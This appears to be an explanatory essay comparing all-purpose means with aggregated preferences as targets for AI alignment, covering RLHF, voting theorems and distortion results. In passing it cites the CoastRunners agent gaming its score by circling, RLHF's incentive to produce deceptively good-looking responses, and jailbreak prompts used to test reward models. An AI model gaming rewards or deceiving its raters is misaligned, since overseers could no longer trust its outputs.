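# Should AI be aligned to all-purpose means or to aggregated human preferences?

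## The two proposed targets and where they disagree

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. It requires an alignment target, which is whatever the system should promote or comply with. The target is separate from the technique used to get a system to pursue it. For example, a developer could use much the same training method to make one chatbot do whatever its user asks and another look after its user's health. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates two questions that people often conflate when they talk about "alignment": which object somebody wants to align, and which properties that object should have. The dispute over all-purpose means and aggregated human preferences is about the second question.

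Choosing a target can be fairly easy when an AI has one user and one narrow task, but it is harder when the system serves many people who disagree about how to live. Philosophers call a person's view of what makes a life worth living a conception of the good. One person organises her life around prayer and family, another around getting rich, and an AI that advises a government on working hours will affect them both. Thoughtful people go on disagreeing about value despite evidence and argument, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even somebody who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reject it.

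Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty of specifying a target into three problems. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes, partly because AI systems can change what people want. A proposal that eases one problem can easily make another worse, as roughly happens with the two proposals below.

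### The two proposals in their simplest form

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. She may state it, show it in her choices, or arrive at it only after reflection. The proposal to align AI with aggregated preferences is to learn how each person ranks the possible outcomes, combine the rankings by a fixed rule (preference aggregation), and have the AI promote the outcome that ranks highest. Much of the proposal's appeal is that the AI's designers don't need to take a view about what people ought to want. Desire theories of well-being also support the proposal. On these theories, a person's well-being consists in the fulfilment of her preferences or desires (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). If these theories are right, an AI that satisfied a person's preferences would have nothing further to do for her well-being.

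The rival proposal starts from all-purpose means, which are things useful for pursuing many different conceptions of the good, such as money, rights, health and skills. (Rawls's list of "primary goods" is the best-known version.) The devout woman and the man who wants to get rich can both use good health and the protection of the law. So the AI promotes people's holdings of these means and lets them decide how to use them. Since there are several means, the AI also needs an index, a rule that combines amounts of each into one number or ranking. Without one, it could not tell whether someone with more money and less free time is better or worse off. *Research Notes*, a forum post, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It proposes survival, self-determination, self-improvement, invention and growth as the species' targets, on the grounds that they leave room for whatever goals individuals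 choose.

An index of all-purpose means combines one person's various goods into a single measure. Neither the index nor a record of everyone's preferences determines who should get what, so under either proposal someone still has to choose a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. That rule could add up gains and losses across people or give priority to the worst-off.

Supporters of both proposals say their targets are neutral, meaning that they do not favour one conception of the good over another. But a target can be neutral in one sense and not in others. It is neutral in justification if the case for it does not assume that some conception of the good is correct. It is neutral in aim if its designers do not intend to advance any particular conception, and neutral in effect if following it does not in practice make some ways of life easier than others. For example,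 the designers of an AI that raises everyone's income might defend it without relying on any view about the good life or wishing to promote one, but the AI could still do much more for someone who wants to get rich than for a monk under a vow of poverty.

### What alignment researchers use now

Current research focuses far more on human preferences than on all-purpose means. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first collect preferences by asking people which of two AI outputs is better. They then train a reward model to predict these comparisons, and train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

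For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four heavily cited works on training AI with human feedback. They kept the 94 that deal centrally with value alignment and read each one against a list of questions. Of these 94, 79% neither define nor describe what "values" means. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of them, while 9% base values on principles instead. About 87% explicitly or implicitly use utility maximisation, treating alignment as raising a single score, and 91% don't name a particular group of humans whose values the AI should follow.

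The 82% is probably too high for the field at large, because papers that cite the founding works on human feedback are likely to lean towards preferences. The 79% is also less reliable than it looks, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value and about 85% of the time on whether it works with preferences or principles.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a review that sampled papers differently, gives a milder picture. It covers 281 papers from the main archive of research on language processing. The largest group, 75 papers or a little over a quarter, treats alignment as aggregating and optimising preferences. Another 66 deal more directly with values, morality or culture. But here too there was vagueness, and when annotators tried to label what an AI system was meant to do in each paper, they most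 often chose "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska also observe that the availability of preference data shapes the work on preference optimisation. This suggests that researchers use preferences at least as much because they are convenient as because of any argument that they are the right target. According to IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, most systems deployed at scale rest on the idea that an AI which behaves in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values.

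### Ben's two offers

The two targets can disagree about which option is better. Suppose an AI can give Ben either 1 unit of money and 7 units of free time (the time offer) or 9 units of money and 3 of free time (the money offer). An index of all-purpose means that weights the two goods equally adds them up, so the money offer scores higher, 12 to 8. Ben values a unit of time three times as much as a unit of money, so his own score is money plus three times free time. On that score, the time offer is better, 22 to 18.

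| | Money | Free time | Equal-weight index | Ben's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time offer | 1 | 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 |
| Money offer | 9 | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 × 3 = 18 |

An AI that follows the index makes the money offer. Ben wants the time offer.

The disagreement comes entirely from the weights. Write w for the worth of a unit of time, counted in units of money. The time offer scores higher when 1 + 7w is greater than 9 + 3w, that is, when w is above 2. The index sets w at 1 and Ben sets it at 3. Raising the index's weight to 2.5 would bring it into line with Ben, and would then give the wrong answer for anyone whose w really is 1. No single weight suits both. On the other hand, if the AI could offer 9 units of money and 7 of time, the weights would stop mattering, since that beats both offers for anybody who puts some positive value on each good. The two targets conflict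 over trade-offs, where getting more of one good means giving up some of another. (They can also conflict over a person who has no use for one of the goods at all, like the monk.)

Somebody who favours preferences will object that Ben has to live with the result but did not choose the equal weights. An AI that gives him the money offer is giving him the option he ranks lower and counting it as help. The designer of the index can't avoid this objection by setting w to 3 for Ben and to other values for other people, because that would in effect adopt the preference target.

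A defender of the index has several replies, some stronger than others. One is that money has uses that Ben's score leaves out, such as buying time. If each unit of money bought one unit of free time, Ben could take the money offer, spend all 9 units, and end up with 12 units of time. The time offer would get him only 8, even after he spent its one unit of money. The money offer would then be better by Ben's own standard, and it stays better as long as a unit of money buys more than half a unit of time. The reply fails if time costs more than that, or if Ben's employer sets his hours and won't let him trade pay for time off.

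Another reply is that the AI may have inferred the figure of 3 from choices Ben made when he was tired, or when he had given up hope of ever earning much. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have lived with deprivation may reconcile themselves to it and come to want less. The index requires no such inference about Ben. However, someone has to choose its weights, so using it reduces the epistemic problem but makes the normative one harder.

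The last reply is that Ben's scores cannot be compared directly with other people's. His 22 and 18 show his ranking and how strongly he trades one good against the other, but multiplying both by ten would describe his preferences equally well. So the AI cannot conclude from Ben's 22 and a neighbour's 15 that Ben gains more. It needs either an assumption that makes the two scales comparable or a rule, such as a vote, that uses only rankings. The index avoids this particular problem because it measures everyone's money and time on the same scale.

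The equal-weight index is wrong about what Ben wants now, and none of these replies changes that. Its defender has to argue that an AI serving Ben and his neighbours should consider more than what he wants now.

### Where the two targets fall on Gabriel's list

There are other candidates besides preferences and means. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with, mostly using the simple case of one person and one AI.

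An AI could follow instructions, but the long-standing worry is that it would take them too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. A program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. An AI that followed expressed intentions would understand what Midas meant. But intentions can be based on bad information or aimed at harming somebody, and a system that works faster than people will meet situations its user never formed an intention about.

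An AI could draw on revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, in such cases because they are observable. But they are hard to interpret, since many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour the best choice, and picking one requires debatable assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also reflects addiction and spite as well as considered wishes. Gabriel's fourth option, informed preferences, tries to correct for some of this by asking what the person would want if she were rational and knew the facts, but somebody has to design the correction. Gabriel also notes, drawing on David Hume, that full information is compatible with any goal, including a cruel one.

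The fifth option is a person's interest or well-being, "objectively speaking". Gabriel lists goods that widely held accounts of well-being include, such as health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. But he finds the option incomplete, because an act can be in my interest even if I have no right to do it (stealing, for example), and because the option gives no rule for trading one person's interests against another's. That leads him to the sixth option, values, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

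The proposal to aggregate preferences takes the third or fourth item on this list and adds a rule for combining people. Suppose Ben's behaviour reveals his weight of 3, but he would lower it to 1.5 if he learned how small his pension will be. His revealed preference favours the time offer, but his informed preference favours the money offer by 13.5 to 11.5. The equal-weight index also favours the money offer. Two people who both say that an AI should satisfy preferences can therefore disagree about what it should do for Ben.

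The index of means is closest to interest or well-being, without being identical to it. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish what is intrinsically good for a person from what is instrumentally good, or valuable as a way to something else. On an objective account of well-being, health and education are part of what makes a life go well. A defender of the index needs only the weaker claim that they are useful to people with very different ideas of a good life. People who could never agree on the stronger claim might agree on that one. The drawback is that means are valuable only for what a person can do with them, so an index can rise while someone's life, as she sees it, gets no better.

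Gabriel himself favours aligning AI with values. He wants principles that leave room for human direction inside a moral framework, and he wants people to arrive at them by a fair process. The processes he considers include a public vote and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Either process could select one of the two targets. For example, a population might vote to have its AI systems promote an index of means, and so choose a standard that overrides some of its own preferences in individual cases. Großmann, discussing a later version of the fair-process idea, finds it more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but he objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The objection applies to both targets, since somebody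 has to set the weights in an index or choose the rule that aggregates preferences.

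## How human preferences are learned and aggregated

An AI has to learn Ben's preferences before it can satisfy them. If it also serves his neighbours, somebody has to decide how to combine his preferences with theirs. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns preferences and combines them at the same time, although its designers mostly had a single typical user in mind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading AI labs use RLHF.

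### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first have people, called annotators, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Comparisons are useful because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Next, the developers fit the reward model. They usually assume that its score for each response, r, is related to the annotators' choices by the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

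P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 annotators preferred A to B and there were no other data, A's score would end up about 1 higher than B's. In practice a neural network computes the scores, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

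Finally, the developers train the AI to give responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number k sets how strongly the scores change the probabilities. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7 when k is 1 and by about 148 when k is 5. A small mistake in the scores can therefore have a large effect on what the AI does.

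The 73% in this example could come from similar people who all waver between A and B, or from a population in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The formula treats both cases the same way, so it cannot distinguish a firm minority from noise.

### Assistance games

RLHF rewards whatever annotators approve of, and that can include a response that only looks good. In an assistance game, a person and an AI act together and share a single reward function, which represents what the person wants. The AI doesn't know this function at the start and has to learn it from the person's behaviour while it helps. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes the incentive to deceive, since the AI's success depends on the true reward and not on the feedback it gets. (The AI's uncertainty may also give it a reason to let people switch it off.)

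Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that Ben values a unit of free time at 3 units of money or at 1. It then sees him choose the time offer (1 of money, 7 of time) over the money offer (9 of money, 3 of time). If he values time at 3, the time offer is better for him by 4 points, and if he values it at 1, the time offer is worse by 4. The assistant also needs a model of how reliably Ben picks what he prefers. If it uses the Bradley-Terry formula with these gaps halved, it assumes he picks his better option 88% of the time. His choice then raises the assistant's probability that he values time at 3 from 50% to 88%, and a second choice like it raises that to 98%. While the assistant is still unsure, it can ask him or avoid steps that would be hard to undo.

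The inference depends on the 88% being right. If Ben turned down the money offer because he misread the contract, the assistant would become more confident of the wrong answer each time he repeated the mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual model of "noisily rational" choice because people's errors are systematic, for example when they misjudge small probabilities. It also cites a result that is worse for this kind of inference, which is that behaviour cannot rule out that someone is minimising the satisfaction of her own preferences, even if the assistant favours simpler explanations.

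Assistance games are also hard to compute, because the AI has to plan while considering many possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* presents a test in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing in advance which one. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and separates prediction from the choice of actions. Helping someone build in Minecraft is very different from advising a government on working hours. If an assistance game had many human players with different goals, the shared reward would have to combine those goals, and the rule for combining them would need to come from outside the theory.

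### Pooled comparisons are already a vote

RLHF already contains a rule for aggregating preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when developers fit a single reward model to comparisons pooled from many annotators, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The result assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

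Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fit improves when a response's score is raised if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, or lowered if it wins fewer. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by actual win rate, which gives the Borda order. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this population gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, compared with the actual 40%.

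There is a case for choosing B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, and its critics complain that it favours bland options for the same reason. The result's dependence on C is harder to defend. C can't win, because everybody prefers B to it, but if the developers leave it out, A beats B by 60 to 40. B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses that the developers sample for comparison. Language models produce many slightly different wordings of the same answer, so a few extra paraphrases of C could change whether the AI learns to give A or B.

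Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. This requires someone to define how similar two responses are. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the model. In this example, that apparent data-cleaning step makes A the winner.

Annotators can exploit the rule too. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. Some rules remove the incentive to lie but have drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) concentrates on one such rule, random dictatorship, in which one person, picked by lot, decides for everyone.

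### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

The trouble with C is an instance of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one collective ranking, and he set two conditions. If everybody ranks one option above another, the collective ranking should do the same. The collective order of two options should depend only on how people order those two, so adding or removing a third option makes no difference. He proved that the only rules meeting both conditions are dictatorships, where one person's ranking always becomes the collective one.

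Borda count breaks the second condition, as the example shows. Majority voting on each pair satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Aggregation can still be worthwhile despite Arrow's theorem, since a population may be willing to accept one of these defects. But somebody has to choose which one, and developers who fit a reward model to pooled comparisons have usually made that choice without noticing.

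The rules Arrow considered use only rankings. One way around his theorem is to also use the strength of people's preferences, which their choices between gambles can reveal. If Ben would rather toss a coin between his best and worst outcomes than accept some middle outcome, the middle outcome's utility for him is less than halfway between those of the other two. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that individual and collective preferences over gambles all satisfy the standard consistency axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone also counts equally, it is an unweighted sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this result to justify reward models that add up users' utilities.

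Adding people's scores requires a common scale, though. Suppose the AI has to pick one of the two offers for both Ben and his neighbour Ana. Ben's scores put the time offer ahead by 4, and Ana's put the money offer ahead by 6, so the sum favours money. If Ben's scores are multiplied by ten, which is equally legitimate, the sum favours time by 34. A common convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but then somebody who hardly cares about the choice has as much influence as somebody whose livelihood depends on it. Data about what Ben and Ana choose for themselves can't show which convention is right.

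### Overruling a unanimous preference

Since 2024, researchers have tested alignment methods against conditions from voting theory. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two. Pareto optimality, Arrow's first condition, requires the collective ranking to respect any unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires the aggregation rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

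Borda count always respects unanimity, but RLHF may not, because a real reward model cannot score each response separately. Ge and colleagues studied models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, so that changing a weight to fit one comparison affects many others. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry formula, or with a broad class of similar methods, can violate both conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with six responses. One group of people ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the other ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone puts c′ above c, but the fitted model puts c above c′. Because these two responses have almost identical features, reversing them worsens the model's fit only slightly, which can be outweighed by a better fit to the larger differences between other responses.

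This proves that the failure can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that meets both conditions, using the number of majority contests each response wins. A more practical algorithm, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), produces fewer violations than the standard fit on synthetic and real preference data but doesn't eliminate them.

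### How far training can fall short of the best average

Learning from preference comparisons can break voting theorists' conditions and also leave people less satisfied on average than they could be. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information raises utility by 10 points for each of the 20% who are poor and lowers it by 1 point for each of the others, because it wastes their time. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out.

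Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by her own Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap between her utilities multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks what she prefers. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

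(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10.

The population behind this bound resembles the Pell Grant case. Let β be 5, and suppose 11% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 89% value A at 0 and every alternative at 0.05. The 11% nearly always choose A, while the rest choose against it only 56% of the time because they hardly care. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response, so developers could not tell A apart from the alternatives even with a billion comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.11, and that of each alternative is 0.044. The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because a person who always picks her favourite gives no sign of how much she cares.

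Even without the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice this unavoidable minimum. Adding the penalty can make the distortion grow exponentially with β if the original model mostly produces responses that the developers rarely compare with each other. Because these comparisons are rare, the reward model is fitted less accurately to them and ranks the responses in the wrong order. The penalty then confines the AI to choosing among those same responses.

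Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores, can attain the minimum. It looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three equal groups above, the mix includes all three options. In the 60/40 case, it always gives A, even to the 40% who rank A last. The method can therefore ignore a large minority even though it has the best possible guarantee for average utility.

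The exponential figure may overstate the distortion from RLHF as developers run it. Haghtalab returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which analyses RLHF with limits on how extreme the scores can get. Losses in ordinary data can also be much smaller than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and checking the results against held-back ratings. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. The paper's own method, which takes into account which groups a user belongs to, reduced this to 1.08. However, the worst cases come from minorities with a lot at stake, and people who disagree about coffee have little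 at stake.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Much of this loss comes from collecting too little information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly she feels.

A reward model can also record disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible scores. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. One version still detected the conflict between the two criteria. The response itself accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the two halves were combined,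 compared with 89% and 77% for each half separately.

The researchers then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The new models did so 31% and 32% of the time when answers were ranked by average score. When answers were ranked by the low end of their score ranges, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness was only about two percentage points below the ordinary model's. This is evidence that information about disagreement can be useful, but it is only indirect evidence about people with different ways of life, because the conflict here was between two sets of instructions.

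Other researchers fit several reward models at once. In the 60/40 case, two models together reproduce every majority exactly, which no single set of scores can do. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 40%. A chatbot could then show both answers, draft a compromise, or give each user the answer that suits her. Brodkey and colleagues point out that personalised responses can beat the best single policy. If half the users value only one response and half value only another, any policy that treats them alike achieves half of the possible utility, while a personalised one achieves all of it.

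Personalisation avoids the aggregation problem only where people can have different outcomes. Ben and Ana can each have their own chatbot, but they have to share a law on working hours. For shared decisions, somebody still has to choose a rule for combining preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that designers should choose this rule on principled grounds, because there is no single "true" preference for the reward model to learn.

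### Coherent extrapolated volition

The methods described so far use people's preferences roughly as they are. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed instead that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these predicted wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or where the prediction is too uncertain.

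For Ben, this could mean getting the money offer even though he asks for the time offer, because the AI predicts that learning about his pension would change his mind. In the 60/40 population, if everyone's ranking stays the same after extrapolation, everybody still prefers B to C, so the AI could act to prevent C. But it would have no mandate to choose between A and B.

If people wouldn't agree much even when better informed, the AI either does very little or needs a voting rule for the extrapolated preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies to those as well. There is also more than one way to extrapolate. Ben might end up with a different weight depending on whether he first reads about pensions or first spends a month with his children, and someone has to decide which version of him counts. Nobody has built or tested such a system, and Yudkowsky later wrote that it was not a goal for the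 first advanced AI.

### Why preferences might deserve this authority

One argument for aligning AI to preferences is respect for persons. Ben's working hours are his to decide, and an AI that overrides him treats him as someone to be managed, even if he ends up better off. So the AI has a reason to follow his preferences even when he is wrong about his own good. The argument is strongest for his own hours and much weaker for his wishes about Ana's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the claim that an AI should satisfy one person's preferences from the claim that it should satisfy the aggregate preferences of many, and respect supports the first claim far more directly. If the AI gives everyone A, the only justification it can offer the 40% who rank A last is that it counted their votes.

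People's preferences also reflect things that only they know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the facts about particular circumstances that individuals act on. Ben knows how tired he is and that his father is ill, and his choice of the time offer reflects both without the AI having to learn either. An index with fixed weights doesn't use this knowledge. The argument fails where Ben's choice rests on a mistake, as it may with the pension. It also depends on his preferences being his own, rather than a product of hardship or of the AI itself.

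Aligning AI to people's preferences also makes it easier to hold accountable. If an AI is supposed to do what Ben wants, his complaint that it has misread him is evidence that it has. If it is supposed to serve his real interests, the same complaint can be dismissed as ignorance. Likewise, when preferences are aggregated, a population can recount the votes or try another voting rule. In practice, RLHF is much less accountable than this, since researchers rarely say whose values the AI should follow, and few users could guess that training involves a Borda count. Extrapolated volition is less accountable still, because Ben cannot check a prediction about what he would say if he were wiser. The more an AI's designers correct people's preferences, the less they can appeal to respect or accountability to defend the result.

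## Objections to aggregated preferences, and the replies

Designers have a reason to correct people's preferences when following them seems to give a bad result. Five objections suggest this will happen often. Preferences can leave out people's reasons, adapt to deprivation, burden other people too much, or be hostile to others, and the AI meant to satisfy them can change them. Defenders of aggregation usually reply by proposing a filter, so that the AI counts only some preferences. But if designers need a view about what is good for people in order to choose the filter, aggregation loses much of its original appeal.

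### The four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call four related theses "preferentist" and think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Aligning AI to all-purpose means avoids only some of the four.

| Preferentist thesis | Does an index of means avoid it? |
|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent | Mostly |
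| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard | No |
| An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences | Yes |
| An AI aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences | Yes |

An AI that counts Ben's money and free time mostly avoids relying on the first thesis, because it doesn't have to work out his utility function from his choices. But it still has to predict what he will do with the money, and designers who set the weights by studying what people choose are relying on the first thesis again. As for the second thesis, an AI that maximises the expected value of an index is an expected-utility maximiser, with the index as its utility function. Switching from preferences to means therefore doesn't help someone whose main worry is maximisation.

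### Missing reasons and values that resist ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central complaint about using preferences to represent values goes roughly as follows.

- A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not why.
- Without her reasons, an AI cannot reliably predict what she would want in a new situation.
- She may also hold values that she cannot rank against each other, so that for some choices she has no preference to learn.
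- So an AI that learns a single score for each option will get some new cases wrong, and will invent rankings where the person has none.

Suppose Ben wants free time because his father is ill. An AI that has learned only that Ben gives free time a value of 3 will keep arranging short working hours for him after his father recovers.

As an example of values that resist ranking, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide it. If it doesn't, no pair of scores can represent her attitude, because equal scores would mean that any small bonus decides it, and unequal scores would mean that she already had a preference. Some evidence suggests that such gaps in people's rankings are common. In *Beyond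 Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reports a study in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference, although inattention could explain some of this.

A defender can keep aggregation and give up the single score. Suppose Ben's words and actions show only that he values a unit of free time at between 1.5 and 3 units of money. The money offer is better for him at the bottom of that range and the time offer at the top, so the AI should leave that choice to him. It can still rank 9 units of money and 7 of time above both offers, whatever the exact weight. The same method works for a group if the AI ranks one option above another only when the first scores higher under every admissible set of weights. However, an AI serving millions of people may be able to rank very few options this way.

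The defender can deal with missing reasons by describing the options more fully, so that the AI learns how much Ben values free time *while his father is ill*. This helps, but as the descriptions become more detailed, fewer past choices resemble the next one.

None of this favours an index of all-purpose means. To build one, someone has to weigh money against free time, and a weight of 1 reflects Ben's reasons no better than a weight of 3. If values can't be ranked, an AI should leave more decisions to people whichever target it is aligned to.

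### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Nussbaum described women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

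- People who have gone without something for a long time often come to want it less.
- When people want something less, an aggregate of preferences gives them a weaker claim to it.
- So the aggregate can give people less because they have already had less.

Say an AI has one place on a training course to give away. Carl values the place at 5. Mira would have valued it at 8, but after ten years of being turned down for jobs she values it at 2. The AI gives the place to Carl, so the bad luck that kept Mira from getting those jobs also keeps her off the course.

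Correcting Mira's beliefs may not help, since she could know exactly what the course leads to and no longer want that kind of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about preferences that adapt to oppressive surroundings. The new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so an AI that aims to satisfy informed preferences has no reason to choose one set over the other.

Elster suggested judging a preference by how it formed. On his account, a preference is suspect if it formed without the person intending it, because her options were limited, but not if she deliberately cultivated it. One advantage of this test is that designers can apply it without judging what the preference is for. But suppose a pianist loses the use of a hand and, without ever deciding to, comes to love teaching. Her preference formed in the same way as Mira's, and hardly anyone would want an AI to discount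 it. To treat the two women differently, designers have to judge that Mira's life has become impoverished and the pianist's has not, which is a judgment about what makes a life good.

A less demanding filter is to offer the person the option and see whether the preference survives. Mira could try a course for a month, with no obligation to stay. The designers would not need to believe that education is good for her. But they could not offer her every option, so they would have to explain why she should try a course rather than, for example, a month of sailing. The natural answer, that skills are useful in many kinds of life, is the argument for all-purpose means.

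An AI can also easily see adaptation where there is none. A woman who never asks for schooling may want it badly and be afraid of what her husband would do if she asked. The AI has then misread her preferences, which need no correcting, because her behaviour shows only what she can safely choose. A private conversation with her might be enough to fix the mistake.

### Costly tastes

Rawls imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a similar character, Louis, who develops a taste for plovers' eggs and vintage claret and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied.

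- To make people equally satisfied, an AI has to give more resources to those with costlier tastes.
- Adults are responsible for their tastes, since they can change them or at least plan around them.
- It is unfair to make other people pay for a taste that is someone's own responsibility.
- So satisfaction is the wrong measure of what each person should get.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of money to divide. Ana gets one point of satisfaction from each unit, and Louis needs four units for a point. Equal satisfaction means 20 units for Ana and 80 for Louis. But an AI that maximises total satisfaction would give all 100 units to Ana, because each unit gives her four times as much satisfaction. The objection therefore applies to rules that equalise satisfaction or put the least satisfied first, but not to Harsanyi's sum. The sum has the opposite fault of giving Louis nothing even if he needs four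 units for a point because he uses a wheelchair.

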